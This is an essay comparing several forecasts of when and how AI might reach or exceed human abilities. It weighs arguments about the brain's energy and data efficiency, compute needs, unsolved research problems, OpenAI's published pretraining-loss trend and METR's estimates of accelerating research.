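Steven Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, who both write about the prospects for AI, agree that people learn from far less data than today's AI systems do, and that these systems lack something fundamental. Byrnes thinks superhuman AI could arrive suddenly once somebody finds the missing idea, and might run on a single cheap computer. Bouchard thinks AI with a person's general abilities is very unlikely within five to ten years. In a 2026 essay, Samuel Knoche, who doubts that anything fundamental is missing, called these conclusions nearly opposite. Byrnes replied that they sounded very compatible, and in principle they are, because an idea can be hard to find but need little computing power to use. Knoche then changed his wording to say that the two disagree about risk and timing.

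### Room above the brain

Cannell's forecast in *Brain Efficiency* rests on the premises that the brain is close to the physical limits on energy efficiency for ordinary computers, and that computers will match it only when they are close to those limits too. He concludes that AI will reach the human level near the end of Moore's Law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors, when hardware has little room left to improve. If the brain were far from the limits, hardware would have perhaps two decades of improvement left, which AI might achieve much faster by doing the engineering itself.

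Cannell also concludes that AI will have to resemble the brain. He expects it to use similar amounts of data and compute, and to need something like an upbringing. The success of neural networks fits this prediction, but they need far more data than he predicted. He could answer that today's models are not yet the general AI he was forecasting, but they already outperform people at research mathematics without having learned it as people do.

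Cannell's argument is weakest where it moves from hardware to progress as a whole. He leaves software efficiency out of his essay, so even if he is right about the physics, a better algorithm could produce a large gain on existing chips. He does argue that the brain needs very few steps for what it does, and that a superintelligence could therefore not think much faster than an artificial brain on similar hardware. That is plausible for recognising a face, but much less so for mathematics or programming, where people use slow methods they learned at school.

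Yudkowsky starts from the opposite estimate, that the brain is about six orders of magnitude short of the thermodynamic limit. If so, far better thinking machines are physically possible, and human intelligence is nowhere near a ceiling. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the scenario that Yudkowsky in particular argued for a decade or two ago. In it, a small team builds a system that improves itself on very little compute and goes from unimpressive to far more capable than people within days, weeks or perhaps months.

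Yudkowsky's estimate supports the claim that superhuman AI is possible, but it doesn't show that a sudden leap through self-improvement is likely. Nobody can build chips a million times more efficient in a week, because new chips need new factories. Such rapid improvement would have to come from software, and we can't infer from the Landauer limit how much better software could be.

### Many copies of an inefficient machine

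Suppose Cannell is right that no machine will ever beat the brain per watt, and suppose a machine as capable as a person needs 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power. The data-centre site at New Carlisle could still run about 52,000 such machines. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so together they would do the work of about 227,000 full-time employees.

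Memory limits are another reason why the first machine to match a person might have about 1,000 copies running from the start. Cannell notes that a single graphics chip from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at low brain speeds, but had less than a thousandth of the memory required. A developer would need about 1,000 chips to hold one such network. The same chips could then run 1,000 copies at once, although moving the data would take several orders of magnitude more energy per copy than a brain uses.

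With a fixed power supply, a developer can also choose between more copies and faster ones. To make up an example, let a project contain 90 years of work that any number of workers can share, 5 years of thinking in which each step depends on the last, and 5 years of waiting for experiments. If n copies work at v times human speed, the project takes

90/(nv) + 5/v + 5 years

A thousand copies at human speed finish in about 10.1 years. A hundred copies at ten times the speed finish in about 5.6 years, and use roughly the same total power if each copy's power use rises in proportion to its speed, as Cannell estimates. Beyond that, only faster experiments would shorten the time much.

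The physical limits Cannell describes therefore affect how much a large workforce of machines would cost and how quickly it could grow, since more copies would need more chips and power stations. But they don't prevent a company from having such a workforce as soon as one machine is good enough.

### One gaming GPU

Byrnes supplies the argument about software that a sudden leap needs. It runs roughly as follows:

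1. The brain does its work with a modest amount of computation.
2. It can learn things that no existing AI algorithm could learn from the same experience.
3. A much better algorithm than today's therefore exists, and researchers can eventually find it.

Byrnes concludes that a machine that thinks as well and as fast as a person will need "something like one consumer gaming GPU", a graphics card sold for video games, rather than a datacenter. He expects this to be enough to train the machine from scratch and to run it.

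By a rough estimate, the new algorithm he has in mind would have to produce a more capable system than DeepSeek's with less than a hundredth of the compute. If the card does 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain but well within his range, it would do about 6 × 10²² FLOP in 18 years. The main stage of DeepSeek's training used 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the same card more than 3,000 years.

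Memory is a harder problem. A card with 32 gigabytes can hold 64 billion parameters at four bits each, but a brain has about 1,600 times as many synapses. Byrnes, like Carlsmith, argues that biological systems contain a lot of detail that contributes nothing to their function. This is a good reason to ignore much of the chemistry inside a synapse, but a weaker reason to leave out most of the synapses, because a person's knowledge has to be stored somewhere. However, language models store a great deal of knowledge in far fewer connections.

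Knoche objects that the programs that learn most from little experience, such as EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer, do so by computing more for each experience, and only in small, well-defined worlds. Learning language, physics and social life the same way would take far more computing. He thinks training a general AI probably requires at least about a thousand times the compute of the best consumer graphics card. Byrnes answers that his own estimate rests mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only partly on how little data the brain needs. Their disagreement then depends on the first premise, and Carlsmith's main range for the brain's computing covers four orders of magnitude.

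The answer matters for regulation. If training superhuman AI requires a huge cluster of chips, governments can find out who might build it by tracking the chips. Tracking would not work if a gaming card were enough. Knoche expects such controls to remain useful for restricting training, but he is much less sure that they can restrict the use of systems that are already trained.

### Six unsolved problems

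Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* argues that general AI requires progress in basic science, on six problems:

- Hierarchical planning, which means breaking a task into smaller tasks that contain smaller tasks in turn.
- Continual learning, so that a system keeps learning after its developers release it.
- Learning from video.
- Data efficiency.
- Generalisation to things unlike the training data.
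- Reliability.

The second premise is that language models have made no progress on any of these. The third is that nobody understands the science well enough to predict when solutions will come. Bouchard concludes that general AI is very unlikely within the next five to ten years, and that nobody can sensibly say whether it is 30 years away or 120.

Recent results count against the second premise. In a discussion in October 2025, Bouchard argued that mathematicians were using language models only as search tools, and that it would be different if a model could read the mathematical literature when asked and come up with new proofs based on it. Claude did almost exactly this in August 2026 with its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Bouchard's example of poor generalisation was MuZero, a DeepMind program that could play 57 Atari games but not a 58th. GPT-6 Astra has since learned dozens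 of games it had not seen before.

Other parts of the list have held up better. Astra keeps what it learns about a game only in its notes, and robots still can't do complex, open-ended work. Bouchard is also right that reliability can take a lot of resources. If a system's errors fell with more data at the same rate as the data term in the scaling law for language models, each tenfold reduction would take about 500 times as much data. Most jobs have nothing like a proof checker, which could catch errors without that extra data.

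The first premise is doubtful too, because a system might do most human work without learning as efficiently as people. Another participant in the 2025 discussion made this objection, pointing out that machines are much faster and cheaper than people, so they don't need to be as good at everything. Bouchard replied that scientists and journalists meet new ideas all the time, and that AI had not mastered even driving, which is supposed to be routine. Driverless taxis now cover many miles, but Bouchard adds that their makers limit where they go and have people available to help remotely. His reply is strongest for jobs where a machine can't practise in advance, and nobody knows what share of human work that is.

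### An unfair comparison

Knoche accepts that people learn from less data, but thinks most of the apparent gap comes from bad comparisons. People compare a teenager with a network that starts from random parameters, a child who can see and touch things with a model that only reads, or a whole brain with the small computer in a car. He also thinks familiar methods can close most of the remaining gap, including world models, replaying old experience, text written by models, better rewards and larger networks. Most of these methods save data by using more compute, so he concludes that closing the gap will probably take more compute than leading systems use today. On this view, superhuman AI doesn't require a revolution in learning or a long wait, but building it will take far more compute than a hobbyist has.

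Nobody has combined these methods in one system and shown that they are enough. The highest estimates of data savings from the comparison of children and models are a factor of 180 for a network of unlimited size and a factor of 100 for rereading and rewriting text. If the two multiplied in full, they would cut the data needed by a factor of 18,000, which is short of the gap of at least 50,000. However, no developer can build an infinite network, and the two savings probably overlap.

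Knoche concedes that a few ideas are missing, especially on how to train a world model whose knowledge carries over from one task to another. His guess, which could be tested, is that there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with more than 1,000 times the memory of a Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of nonstop, varied driving. That is about 17,500 hours, which is hundreds of times as much driving practice as a teenager gets but less than a fifth of the hours a teenager has spent awake.

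He also points out that machines may not need to close the gap. Even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people, they could still take over many jobs quickly because they are cheap to copy. He expects uneven progress, with superhuman AI programmers arriving well before systems that remember their own experiences over long periods.

### Leaving the problem to AI researchers

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel describes how AI companies hope to handle jobs they can't train a model for in advance. They plan to automate AI research first, and then have the automated researchers find a way for models to learn from less data. The plan assumes that a system can do good AI research without learning as efficiently as a person, and that enough such researchers will discover what human researchers have not. If both are true, poor data efficiency is a temporary problem.

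Patel leaves the first assumption open. He thinks some people wrongly dismiss the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, and others simply assume that "God pops out the other end".

The results in mathematics give the plan some support, since inefficient learners made important discoveries there. AI researchers can also partly check their ideas by training a model with a new method and measuring whether it improves. But these tests take a lot of compute, and small ones can mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A researcher could do 100,000 of the small runs with the compute for one large run, but the small runs would make the method look barely useful.

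An automated researcher may therefore have to draw the right conclusion from a few large experiments, a kind of learning that models are supposed to be bad at. Davidson thinks this problem would slow AI-driven progress only slightly, if companies measure progress the way he guesses they do. The same effect is a problem for Byrnes's argument, because a method that works only in large training runs is no use on a gaming card.

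### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on November 22, 2026, records how well the company's models predict text after *pretraining*, the initial stage in which they learn to predict the next token. A model's *pretraining loss* is its average error in these predictions, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and to pass each limit only after they get better at understanding and monitoring their models.

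The losses are logarithms of *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

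METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that pretraining loss has fallen 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. At the recent pace, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, although a trend less than a year old may not last that long.

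OpenAI also thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. But the record doesn't show that AI caused the change of pace in 2026. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous comment on METR's analysis, gw suggests instead that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of human research at once and use the computing power it had accumulated. If that is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises doubts about the measurements, because OpenAI's test sample is small and its models have not all divided text into tokens in the same way.

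Loss is also an incomplete guide to ability. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general index of ability as 127 and 149. Loss can also break from its trend when measured ability does not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that this happened with OpenAI's loss and two such indexes. METR's hypothesis for this mismatch is that models differ in how much they gain from writing at greater length.

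Even a dependable trend in loss would not give a date for superhuman AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, though it would predict ordinary text badly and so have a high loss. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

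### Why a lower loss is not better data efficiency

A developer can lower a model's loss without improving how it learns, by making the model larger or by training it on more text or on text more like the test. In the scaling law for language models, tripling the data reduces the part of the error due to limited data by about a third, with the same learning method. The model would be better, but it would have learned less from each token on average.

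To show that data efficiency had improved, OpenAI would have to report how many tokens each model trained on, and ideally train an old design and a new one on the same text. If the new design reached the old one's loss with a tenth of the tokens, it would be ten times as data-efficient at that loss. The comparison with people would still be incomplete, because learning to predict code isn't the same as learning a job.

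So the fall in loss is not evidence that anyone has found Byrnes's algorithm or begun to close the gap that Bouchard and Patel describe. It better fits Knoche's forecast of rapid progress from familiar methods and a great deal of compute. It also counts against any forecast that assumes more pretraining no longer improves models.

### Faster research at Anthropic

In November 2026, after seeing internal data, METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research was probably the main reason.

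In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer disputes the reason. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by trial and reward to reason at length. Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company's rate has doubled once, so Anthropic may have made the same change in training later. This would not easily explain a second doubling at either company. It also can't explain the change in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because reasoning training doesn't affect that loss. gw's explanation might account for it.

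Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw if METR is right. The first is that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, and he now thinks this is much more likely to happen early. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, even without more chips. That requires a feedback loop in which AI research produces more capable AI, which does more research, and each round adds more than the last. If each round added only 0.8 times as much as the one before, all the later rounds together would add only four times the first gain.

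Research at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power for experiments. Davidson takes this as evidence against economists who expected such a shortage almost immediately. But a shortage could still appear later, so he has become only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating.

This evidence makes the companies' plan, as Patel describes it, more credible. It weakens Bouchard's forecast of five to ten years, which assumed that progress on the basic problems would come only at the pace of human science. Faster research could also lead to the discovery Byrnes expects sooner, but it doesn't show that the result would run on a gaming graphics card. So far the speed-up has come over months and years from companies with enormous computing power, unlike the old scenario in which a small team makes a sudden leap. The evidence has almost no bearing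 on whether Cannell or Yudkowsky is right about the brain's energy efficiency, since researchers are improving software and training methods, which neither estimate covers.

| Forecaster | Belief about the brain | Inference | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell | It is near the physical limits on energy efficiency | AI will resemble the brain, and hardware leaves little room for a sudden leap | AI reaches the human level with very unbrain-like methods, then improves enormously within months |
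| Yudkowsky | It is about six orders of magnitude short of the limits | Machines can far surpass people, perhaps very quickly | AI stalls just above the human level despite years of better hardware and research |
| Byrnes | It runs a far better algorithm on modest compute | Once somebody finds the algorithm, one gaming GPU will be enough | AI learns as people do, but still needs a data centre after years of refinement |
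| Bouchard | It learns in ways that nobody knows how to copy | General AI is very unlikely within five to ten years | Within that time, AI learns unfamiliar jobs from a few examples and retains the skills |
| Knoche | Its advantage comes mostly from prior experience, size and known kinds of learning | Familiar methods can close most of the gap, at the price of more compute | Very large systems that combine these methods still need thousands of times as much experience |
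| Patel | It learns from thousands to millions of times less data | Companies will rely on AI researchers to find a better way to learn; whether they can is open | AI does most AI research for years, but each new skill still takes hundreds of human experts |
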